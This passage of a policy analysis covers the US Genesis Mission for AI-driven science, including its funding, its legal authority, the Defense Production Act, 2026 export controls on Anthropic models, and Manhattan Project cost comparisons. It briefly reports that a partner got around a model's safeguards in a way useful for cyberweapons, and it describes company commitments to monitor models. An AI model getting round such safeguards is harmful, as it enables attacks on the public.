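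Until then the department is running on a continuing resolution, which Trump signed on September 2. The new AI office gets nothing under the resolution because it had no money in fiscal 2026. The Energy Department can keep paying for Genesis from its other offices' budgets, but it doesn't have the supercomputer money it requested. By late November the White House was asking for exceptions in another stopgap, most prominently for munitions, a new battleship and missile defense, according to a notice in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If the next stopgap lasts into January, the funding decision will pass to a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

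Gil has said he has "no bigger priority" than Congress, and that Genesis can't reach the scale he wants unless lawmakers adopt it as their own. He has been giving them demonstrations and technical help for months. He has had some success, since neither chamber's appropriators proposed to stop the mission. But they have so far refused to give Genesis a large budget of its own.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

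The Office of Science received $8.25 billion for fiscal 2026, only $10 million more than the year before. Over the same period it helped pay for hundreds of millions of dollars in Genesis awards. There are two main ways to fit these awards into a flat budget. The department could have given the Genesis label to AI work it was going to fund anyway, in which case nobody lost money but the mission added little. Or it could have spent less on something else. The Institute for Progress found that Genesis took over existing work, which suggests the first explanation is right for at least some of the money, but the second could still explain the rest.

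Nuclear and particle physicists have been especially worried about the second possibility. In March 2026 the department announced that it would merge the two divisions that fund them, citing "synergy". The same month it opened the $293 million Genesis competition.

Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* estimates that an 18% cut to nuclear physics grants, followed by redirecting another 10% to Genesis, would leave one in three researchers whose grants expire in fiscal 2026 without a renewal. Granted AI sells software to grant applicants, so it has an interest in worrying them. The arithmetic is also loose, since the two reductions together would take about 26% off the total, which is less than a third.

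Redirecting money to Genesis can cut a program's renewals by a larger percentage than it cuts the total budget. Suppose a program spends $90 million a year on three-year grants, and a third of them expire each year. If officials redirect $9 million, or 10%, to Genesis and still pay existing grants in full, the whole cut falls on the $30 million for renewals, which shrinks by 30%. Congress offered some protection for existing grants in the report that accompanied the fiscal 2026 law. According to Mondaq, lawmakers told the department not to terminate an award because it no longer fitted the agency's priorities. But officials can still change what they fund by not renewing grants that end on schedule.

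University physics budgets are small enough that redirecting even part of them matters. The Department of Energy (2026) told physicists in May that it was spending $430.6 million on particle physics research, of which about 30%, or roughly $129 million, was going to universities. Redirecting a tenth of the university share would free about $13 million, enough for around 20 of the small Genesis projects. That is a minor sum for a program advertised in the billions, but many of the professors who lost it would have to stop hiring graduate students.

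Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. Earlier, in December 2025, he also told the House Science Committee that there was no tension between his new offices and basic science. He argued that past success in basic research had made it possible to build new industries, and that the government should now do so. The department's ordinary awards in March 2026 support him to some extent, since they included nuclear and particle physics. But Gil agreed to lead the science side of a department that requested much less money for those fields for 2027, and that proposal is very similar to the diversion he denies.

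Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, told Riddle that in January 2026 the government abruptly informed him that a program whose grant he was trying to renew was ending. He then won a Genesis award for using AI to design genomes, because his laboratory already developed AI algorithms. A colleague with an equally good project but no use for AI would have had nothing to apply for. Favoring AI projects could be sensible if they produce more per dollar, but the department has only begun to find out whether they do.

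The dispute over the National Science Foundation (NSF) involves more money. On July 22, the day of the summit, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Kratsios about reports that the administration was taking nearly $1 billion of NSF's appropriation for a $1.5 billion project backed by his office. She asked where the money was and whether it was part of the $5 billion for Genesis. According to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*, he replied that he wasn't familiar with the details at NSF and talked about the value of large national challenges. He denied that the White House was involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds.

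His answer leaves the main question open, because the White House could stay out of individual grants and still decide that $1 billion should go to a different kind of project. Kratsios had also just told the committee that some of the $5 billion would come from NSF. Lofgren had news reports and confidential sources, but no public document showing that the missing $1 billion had gone to Genesis. It is unclear how much of that money, if any, is part of the $5 billion.

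Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff in the White House science office under President Biden, had made a broader objection in April. He welcomed the $293 million call but worried that Trump had also proposed cutting NSF by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That cut would be more than 16 times the size of the call. He pointed out that NSF had for decades supported research that led to modern AI, and said that biologists and mathematicians might produce the next advances. NSF's representative told Liu that its work and the Energy Department's were complementary. Their purposes may be complementary, but that doesn't address the concern about the size of NSF's budget.

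NSF grants were already falling before Congress acted on that proposal. At the July hearing Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, cited figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants. Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, the number of grants had dropped by 55% and their total value by 30%. Congress had given the foundation about the same amount in 2026 as in 2025, so lower appropriations can't explain most of the drop. Some grants were probably just delayed, since the fiscal year had ten weeks left. Kratsios said that the foundation was being more careful about matching grants to the administration's priorities and that he wanted the numbers to come back up, but he did not say what would happen to the money in the meantime.

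## What legal power does the Genesis Mission carry?

The Genesis order created no new legal power. Trump addressed it to his own officials, and it doesn't require companies, universities or private researchers to do anything. The government did use its power over AI companies in 2026, and in June two of the world's most capable models became unavailable within hours of a letter from Washington. But officials at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House used that power under laws unrelated to Genesis.

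### What the order can and can't do

A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but he can't give them new ones. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the Genesis order "cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority". In the Federal Register text, Trump uses the standard formula, citing only his authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming a particular statute. When he used the Defense Production Act for energy projects in April 2026, he named the section that authorized him to do so.

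He also wrote in seven places that the work depends on available money. Six of these conditions cover the August demonstration, the expanded list of challenges, other agencies' use of the platform, the plan for sharing their data, joint funding competitions and the fellowships. The seventh covers the whole order, so the other six add nothing legally. But an official who doesn't want to take part can still point to the one about his own task.

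Nobody can sue to enforce the order, because Trump included a standard clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government. For example, a university that hired staff expecting the fellowship program to start in 2026 couldn't ask a judge to make Kratsios start one. It could still sue under another law, for instance if the department broke the terms of a grant. Otherwise enforcement is political, and Trump can press Wright or fire him. A later president can cancel the order with a signature, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI.

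Wright's power is strongest over the national laboratories. The Energy Department owns them, and contractors run all but one of the 17, so he can direct their work through contracts that long predate Genesis. He can't direct the Pentagon, NASA, or OpenAI.

The order gives Congress no formal role either, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted. But Wright's annual report to the president must list any new authorities the mission needs, and that list would be a natural starting point for a bill. An authorization act could say who runs Genesis and what it is for, approve spending levels for several years, and keep the mission going under a president who disliked it. The fiscal 2027 spending drafts would do much less, since even the Senate's proposed ceiling for Genesis would normally last only for that year.

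### What the companies agreed to

Trump told Wright to work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements, user facility partnerships or "other appropriate arrangements". Congress had authorized the main tools years earlier.

Under a cooperative research agreement, a laboratory contributes staff time, equipment and know-how to a joint project with a company but can't give the company cash. The company can contribute cash, and the two can keep the results confidential for up to five years. Congress created these agreements in 1986 and extended them to the contractor-run laboratories in 1989. User facilities are large shared machines such as X-ray sources and supercomputers. Researchers who publish their results generally use them for free, while companies that want to keep results private pay the full cost.

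The department can also sign "other transactions", a power it has had since 2005. These are contracts outside the usual rules for federal purchasing and grants, so the two sides can negotiate terms on matters such as intellectual property. A software company that has never kept its accounts to federal standards may find this the only acceptable way to take federal money.

The memorandums of understanding that 24 organizations signed in December 2025 got the most publicity but are legally weaker than any of these. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes them as "interested in collaborating". Each had either answered a public request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories.

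A company that signed a memorandum of understanding apparently has to do very little. The department's announcement lists no duties, deadlines or penalties. Such memorandums normally record what two parties hope to do together, and Oracle's isn't binding. The terms may differ between companies, since the startup Radical AI "went back and forth" with the department to customize its memorandum, according to FedScoop. Google DeepMind made a valuable offer to give scientists at all 17 laboratories accelerated access to its AI tools for science, but it did so in a blog post, quoted in PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.

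If a company withdrew, the department would lose whatever the company had offered, and the company would lose some goodwill and probably its access to the department's data and facilities. If the company had signed only a non-binding memorandum, the department could not sue it for breach of contract. A company takes on binding obligations only when it signs something further, such as a research agreement or an award with milestones, and these would normally have their own terms for ending early. The consortium also gives access in return for contributions.

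The order does affect companies that want that access. Wright must set rules on vetting, cybersecurity, export controls and who owns the inventions, which companies can avoid by not taking part. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) advised the law firm's clients to watch for this guidance, because it would determine who could collaborate and what rules they would have to follow.

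### How a DX rating would work

The commissioners wanted much stronger legal powers for their AGI program. They asked for a DX rating, which would have applied the compulsory part of the Defense Production Act.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he thinks this is necessary for national defense. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including one that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government.

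The Commerce Department runs the Title I priority system, which has two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Energy Department already uses ratings for nuclear weapons work, and the Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of its most urgent programs. A company normally has to accept a rated order for something it sells, at its usual prices. It also has to put the rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority extends down the supply chain.

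Suppose a company can deliver 10,000 AI chips a month and has an order for 40,000 from one cloud provider, followed by an order for 30,000 from another. A national laboratory then orders 20,000 for an AGI program. Without a rating, the laboratory receives its chips in months eight and nine. With a DX rating and a delivery date two months away, it receives them all in the first two months. The first cloud provider then receives its chips in months three to six instead of one to four, and the second in months seven to nine instead of five to seven. If the Air Force had a DO order due at the same time as the laboratory's, the Air Force would also have to wait.

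The factory still makes 90,000 chips in nine months. The DX rating changes who gets them first, and everyone else waits two months longer. This would greatly help a single government project that was short of chips, but the commissioners wanted the rating for AI supplies in general. If the government gave every leading AI company DX orders, the companies would all get ahead of hospitals and carmakers but not ahead of each other. They would also compete with the weapons programs that already have the rating.

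A larger problem is that many of the factories are abroad. Nvidia and AMD are American, but Taiwanese factories make most of their advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. An American rating doesn't bind a factory in Taiwan. The government would have to ask for priority there or rely on the growing number of advanced chip plants in the United States.

### The limits of the Defense Production Act

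The Act would not let a president take over an AI company, though some people talk as if it would. Congress gave the government broader powers in 1950, including the power to requisition property and to set prices and wages, but let them lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act also provides no money by itself. Title III incentives need funding from Congress, and an agency has to pay for what it buys with a rated order.

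It is unclear whether the government can make a company do work it doesn't want to do. The question became a practical one in February 2026. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", and on February 24 he threatened to use the Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

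In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' was well established. The Pentagon could therefore get Claude sooner on the terms other customers get. He thought its power to make Anthropic supply Claude without the contract limits was much more doubtful. The government could argue that this would be the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the Act's very broad language on allocating services somewhat favored the government on this question.

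Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be even harder to defend. A retrained model looks a lot like a new product, and the regulations let companies reject rated orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what values to train into a model, though courts have not settled that question. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the law to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

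Hegseth never tested any of this. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the threat and was instead treating Anthropic as a "supply chain risk." Rozenshtein pointed out that the two positions fit together oddly, since the threat implies that the company's technology is essential to the military and the label implies that it is a danger to the military. He also noted that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone made the company change its behavior.

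The difficulties would be greater for an AGI program. If a president wanted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pool their researchers and train one model, a bold government lawyer might argue that the Act's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" covers it. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, and the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Nothing in the Act stops an unwilling researcher from resigning. So the DX rating would have solved the commission's problem of getting equipment, but the harder task of bringing the researchers together would have depended on the contracts.

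### Is the Act in force?

The Act was in force in early December 2026. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, the same day the Energy Department's stopgap funding runs out.

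Trump has used the Act often in 2026. In April he authorized the Energy Department to offer financial incentives for coal, oil, gas, the electricity grid and other large energy projects, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* (2026). In the summer he used the Act's voluntary agreements to get weapons companies to work together on munitions shortages. In October he invoked the Act for oil again. The Energy Department therefore has permission to use some of its powers under the Act for the power supply that AI needs, but not for AI research.

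If Congress lets the Act lapse again, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained during the 2025 lapse. Orders that already have a rating keep it.

A longer renewal could make the commission's idea harder to carry out. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can now issue a rating if he judges it "necessary or appropriate" and finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Under the bill he would have to declare an emergency over AI, or perhaps apply an existing one to it. Trump declared a national energy emergency in 2025, so this might not be much of an obstacle. The Senate had no matching bill in August.

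### What the government could do in the 1940s

General Groves had much stronger legal backing. In December 1941, days after Pearl Harbor, Congress let President Roosevelt reorganize agencies as he wished and let them sign contracts without following the usual rules. In March 1942 it strengthened the president's power to put defense orders first and ration materials. It also let the government take possession of land before a court had decided the price.

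When Groves took over the Manhattan Project, its priority rating was too low to get the scarce materials it needed. He drafted a letter letting the project use AAA, the highest rating, and took it to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board. Nelson refused until Groves said he would recommend that Roosevelt abandon the project because the board wouldn't cooperate. Groves then mostly used lower ratings and kept AAA for emergencies, since using it too often would have disrupted other war production. A modern DX rating would give an AGI program a similar advantage.

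For the Manhattan Project, the Army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for what became Oak Ridge. Around 3,000 people had to leave, some with only a few weeks' notice, and many thought the government paid them too little. At Los Alamos, Army censors read the scientists' mail. Most plant workers didn't know what they were making. In 1943 the government asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic research, and nearly all of them complied. The Army also assigned drafted soldiers with scientific training to the laboratories.

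During the Manhattan Project, the government compelled companies less than one might expect. Groves persuaded the chemical company Du Pont to build and run the plutonium reactors, though its managers doubted the project would work and worried about their reputation. The company agreed to do it for its costs plus one dollar. It's hard to imagine a frontier AI company accepting those terms today, but the example shows that a Manhattan Project can rely on contracts when the companies believe there is an emergency.

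The strongest law came after the war, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. It also ended private patents on atomic weapons. Information about making atomic weapons or bomb material became "restricted data", which was secret as soon as anyone wrote it down, even someone who had never worked for the government. In 1954 Congress relaxed the monopoly and let companies run reactors under license, but it kept the secrecy rule.

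An equivalent law for AI would give the government ownership of the largest data centers and of frontier models' weights (their trained parameters). It would also make new training methods secret, even those invented by a graduate student. Such a law would be hard to enforce and would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects researchers who publish their findings. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

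Genesis takes almost the opposite approach. Trump told Energy Secretary Chris Wright to protect companies' trade secrets and write clear rules for selling what the mission produces. The 1940s secrecy rule still applies to some Genesis work because the Department of Energy also designs nuclear weapons, but it covers the weapons data, not the AI.

### Power over AI companies in 2026

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within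 hours.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains the likely legal mechanism in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology, and the department's regulations count showing that technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments, but it can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to a model.

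It wasn't clear that the law reached this far. Model weights are plainly exportable technology, but Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so controlling their export wouldn't affect ordinary users. The department could also argue that some of what a model writes, such as instructions for a cyberattack, is controlled technology, but that would justify restricting those answers more easily than banning all foreign use. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, so the House passed a bill in January to extend it to remote access.

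The government's reasons also varied a little. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a letter to the department, House members said they believed he had relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). That section deals with foreign military intelligence, so the two accounts are consistent. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, talked mainly about a trusted partner that had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help with a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models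 could also find.

No court settled the matter. The department first allowed release to trusted partners, then ended the restriction on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it wasn't immediately clear what had changed. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). One department therefore imposed and removed the control, and outsiders never learned what standard it had applied.

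Trump had also signed an order on June 2 setting up a voluntary testing system. National security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and a developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the system, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

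The framework is nominally voluntary, but companies appear to have little room to refuse. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports this as part of a wider shift away from leaving the industry alone. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, describes the program as a licensing system that companies can't really refuse. This shared conclusion deserves some weight because the two groups disagree about so much else. The timing also supports it, since OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after Anthropic had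 lost both its models, which would probably persuade a company to comply even without a statute.

The September accord is milder. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on September 29. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the safeguards work, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A company that broke its public promise might face a complaint for deceiving customers, but the accord gives the government no power to inspect a model or stop its release.

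A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A president can set up such a group at any time, but joining it gives its members no new powers. In late 2026 the force was a way to coordinate policy at a high level, and it might become more than that if Trump gave it control over something.

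### Control without mobilization

Much of this can fairly be called control without mobilization, if "control" means the ability to stop something. In June the government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market in an afternoon, but not that it could make a company build one or choose what the company worked on next. The wartime government's strongest powers, by contrast, let it get steel and copper to a project and keep people working on it.

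This arguably understates the government's influence. Officials who can delay any release can ask for a lot in return, and may never have to put the request in writing. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" made by intervening in one company at a time. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes it as this administration's usual way of governing, which relies on broad discretion. In principle, a president could use the same pressure to push the companies toward a common goal, such as AGI.

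In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military used its models. In a June letter, the Commerce Department sought tighter limits on who could use them. The two departments weren't entirely at odds, since Hegseth welcomed the letter, but their demands didn't amount to a plan for building better AI. Anthropic had signed its Genesis memorandum two months before the February dispute, and the memorandum did not protect it from either demand.

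This kind of power could hurt Genesis itself. Its scientists depend on models that private companies train, and the Commerce Department could restrict one of those models overnight without asking Wright or Gil, a risk Groves did not face with the Manhattan Project's uranium.

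## How large was the original Manhattan Project, and what would an equal effort cost today?

The Manhattan Project cost $2.19 billion between 1942 and 1946. In 1944, its most expensive year, it cost $939 million, about 0.4% of US economic output and 1% of all federal spending. An equal effort in 2026 would cost roughly $14 billion a year after adjusting for inflation, $74 billion at the same share of federal spending, or $130 billion at the same share of the economy. Even the lowest figure is more than 50 times the $265 million that is the best candidate for new federal money in the Genesis Mission.

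### Spending by year

Most published figures go back to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Groves, posted their monthly table in a comment on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), an article by a historian of nuclear secrecy. The shares of GDP below use GDP figures from EconDataUS's *Federal Receipts and Outlays*, averaged to convert fiscal years to calendar years.

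| Year | Spending | Share of GDP | In 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | $16 million | 0.01% | $0.24 billion |
| 1943 | $345 million | 0.18% | $5.2 billion |
| 1944 | $939 million | 0.44% | $14.1 billion |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.27% | $9.2 billion |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.13% | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $2,191 million | | $33 billion |

Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to a peak of $111 million in August 1944. The original plan was to spend about $148 million by the end of 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). By then the project had spent $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the overrun. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the report calls essentially a "blank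 check", without knowing what it was for. House appropriators asked for more detail on the costs of Genesis, which involved a far smaller sum.

The same report gives 1946 as the project's peak year, which must be a mistake. Its peak shares, 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending, fit 1944. In 1946 the shares would have been about 0.13% and 0.5%.

### Factories, not laboratories

The Manhattan Project spent $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Oak Ridge received 63% of the money and Hanford 21%. Los Alamos, the desert laboratory people tend to associate with the project, received only 4%. The rest went mainly to raw materials, research elsewhere and overhead.

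Oak Ridge was expensive because uranium isotopes are hard to separate. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. The K-25 plant, which cost $512 million, pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. The Y-12 plant, which cost $478 million, used magnets to bend beams of uranium, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply. Including a small third plant that used heat, enrichment cost about $1 billion, or 53% of the project's total cost. The plutonium works at Hanford cost $390 million.

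The Army paid for several routes to a bomb at once because nobody knew which would work. It spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors. Funding only one method would have cost much less, but the Army might have picked the wrong one.

Wellerstein argues from these figures that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than scientific research. About 73% of the money was for "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, rather than "operations". He thinks the Germans never came close to a bomb more because they lacked such an industry than because of any gap in their physics.

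The point applies fairly well to AI, where computing power plays a role similar to that of the enrichment plants. But AI chips age quickly. Epoch AI's analysts assume that a chip loses all its value in four years, whereas the government kept using its wartime plants long after the war. A country that built an AI program on this scale would soon have to replace much of its hardware.

### The workforce

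The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to a postwar personnel report that Wellerstein found. Los Alamos and its related sites accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Far more people passed through the project than worked on it at any one time, because turnover was very high. Among construction workers, it averaged 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Some left because they were ill, disliked the conditions or had found another job, and supervisors fired many more.

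By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein estimates that roughly 485,000 of these came before the end of August 1945, which would be about one American in 250. The number of people hired was probably a little lower, since someone who left and came back would be counted twice.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 0.2% of the American labor force. The same share of today's labor force of around 170 million would be nearly 400,000 people. An AI program costing the same share of GDP would need far fewer workers, because data centers take many people to build but few to run, and much of the money would go to chip factories in Taiwan. It would therefore disrupt far fewer American lives than the wartime project did.

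### Apollo on the same measures

The Apollo program cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years. In 2008 dollars, that is about $98 billion, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. Apollo cost more than four times as much, but it also lasted much longer. In its peak year, fiscal 1966, it cost $3.0 billion, out of a NASA budget that the Congressional Research Service puts at $4.5 billion. Apollo's cost that year was 0.4% of GDP, the same rounded share as the Manhattan Project's, but 2.2% of federal spending, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share.

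The two shares differ because the government was spending so much on the rest of the war. Federal spending was 43.6% of GDP in fiscal 1944, so even a project that took a noticeable part of the whole economy was a small part of the budget. In the 1960s federal spending was a much smaller share of GDP, so Apollo was more noticeable in the budget.

The report's third case is federal energy research after the oil shock of 1973. At its peak, around 1980, this research took 0.1% of GDP. From 1974 to 2008 it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo, but it is generally considered less successful. The report describes two main differences. The bomb and the Moon landing were each a single goal, while the energy programs had to make fuel cheaper, cleaner and more diverse at the same time. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while energy technology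 had to sell in a market. Genesis would resemble the energy programs on both counts even with more money, because it has 33 challenges and is meant to produce results that companies will use.

### The peak year in 2026 money

There are three reasonable ways to convert the $939 million of 1944.

- **By inflation.** The Congressional Research Service used the GDP price index to convert the project's $2.19 billion into $22 billion in 2008 dollars, multiplying it by 10. Prices on that index have since risen by roughly half. So $939 million × 10 × 1.5 comes to about $14 billion.
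- **By share of federal spending.** Net federal spending was $7.396 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. One percent of that is $74 billion.
- **By share of GDP.** The four quarters of fiscal 2026 in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* average about $32.2 trillion. Taking 0.4% of that gives $129 billion. With the unrounded share of 0.44%, it would be about $141 billion.

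The same steps give these results for both programs, with Apollo's inflation figure based on the average adjustment for the whole program:

| | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Apollo, fiscal 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at the time | $0.94 billion | $3.0 billion |
| In 2026 prices | $14 billion | $23 billion |
| Same share of federal spending | $74 billion | $163 billion |
| Same share of GDP | $129 billion | $129 billion |

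The inflation-adjusted figure is useful for estimating what it would cost to buy the same steel, concrete and labor again, but it depends on the choice of index. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts the $1.19 billion spent at Oak Ridge to $13.6 billion in 1996 dollars, a factor of 11.4. The Congressional Research Service used a smaller factor to reach 2008 dollars, although prices rose between 1996 and 2008. Wellerstein preferred an index based on the cost of production workers, because so much of the work was construction, and got about $30 billion in 2012 dollars for the spending through 1945.

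The share of federal spending better shows how high a priority the government gave a program, though any program looks small by this measure during a world war. The share of GDP is the most useful of the three for judging a mobilization, because it measures how much of what the country could produce went to one purpose. It probably still understates the burden in 1944, because the government gave the project priority over other users of scarce goods, and some of what the project used was not included in its cost. For example, the Treasury lent the Army more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets at Y-12 because copper was needed elsewhere.

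An effort that took the same share of GDP as the whole five-year Manhattan Project would cost about $330 billion today. That is ten times the project's cost in 2026 prices, roughly $30 billion, because the United States was much poorer in the 1940s.

### Genesis on the same scale

Genesis's $265 million is about 1/53 of the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year, in 2026 prices. The fraction is about 1/280 when both are measured as a share of federal spending, and about 1/490 as a share of GDP.

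Because Genesis is new, its budget can also be compared with the Manhattan Project's early spending rather than its peak. The $265 million is close to what the Manhattan Project spent in its first five months, in 2026 prices. But the Manhattan Project then spent more than 20 times as much in 1943 as it had in 1942, and nothing in the fiscal 2027 bills would let Genesis increase its spending at a similar rate.

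If the Energy Department paid out all its awards so far, at most about $780 million, in one year, the Manhattan Project's peak spending would still be about 165 times higher as a share of GDP. The $5 billion that agencies have promised is closer to the project's 1943 spending in 2026 prices. But even if all of it were new money and agencies spent it at once, it would be only 1/26 of the project's peak as a share of GDP. Carl Coe's claim that Genesis is "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo is therefore wrong about spending by any of these measures. Even federal energy research, the least successful of the three older programs, reached a share of GDP that would be worth $32 billion today.

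### How much computing would it buy?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho tried to work out what a program on this scale would mean for AI. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing power, and spend a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's at their peaks. They weren't recommending or predicting such a project.

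They put the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP at $122 billion a year and Apollo's share, which they gave as 0.8%, at $244 billion. They then used the larger sum for three years in a row:

1. Of the $244 billion a year, 80% pays for hardware, which is about $195 billion.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second on an Nvidia H100, at 16-bit precision. Newer chips do 30% more per dollar each year, so three years of purchases add up to about 1.7 × 10²² a second.
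3. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, but developers reach only about 40% of a chip's maximum. That leaves 1.4 × 10²².
4. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

They checked this against a projection of Nvidia's sales. If the project gathered most of the AI chips that American companies were on course to own, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. With the same assumptions about precision and speed, these would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days, the article's headline figure for a training run by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model at the time.

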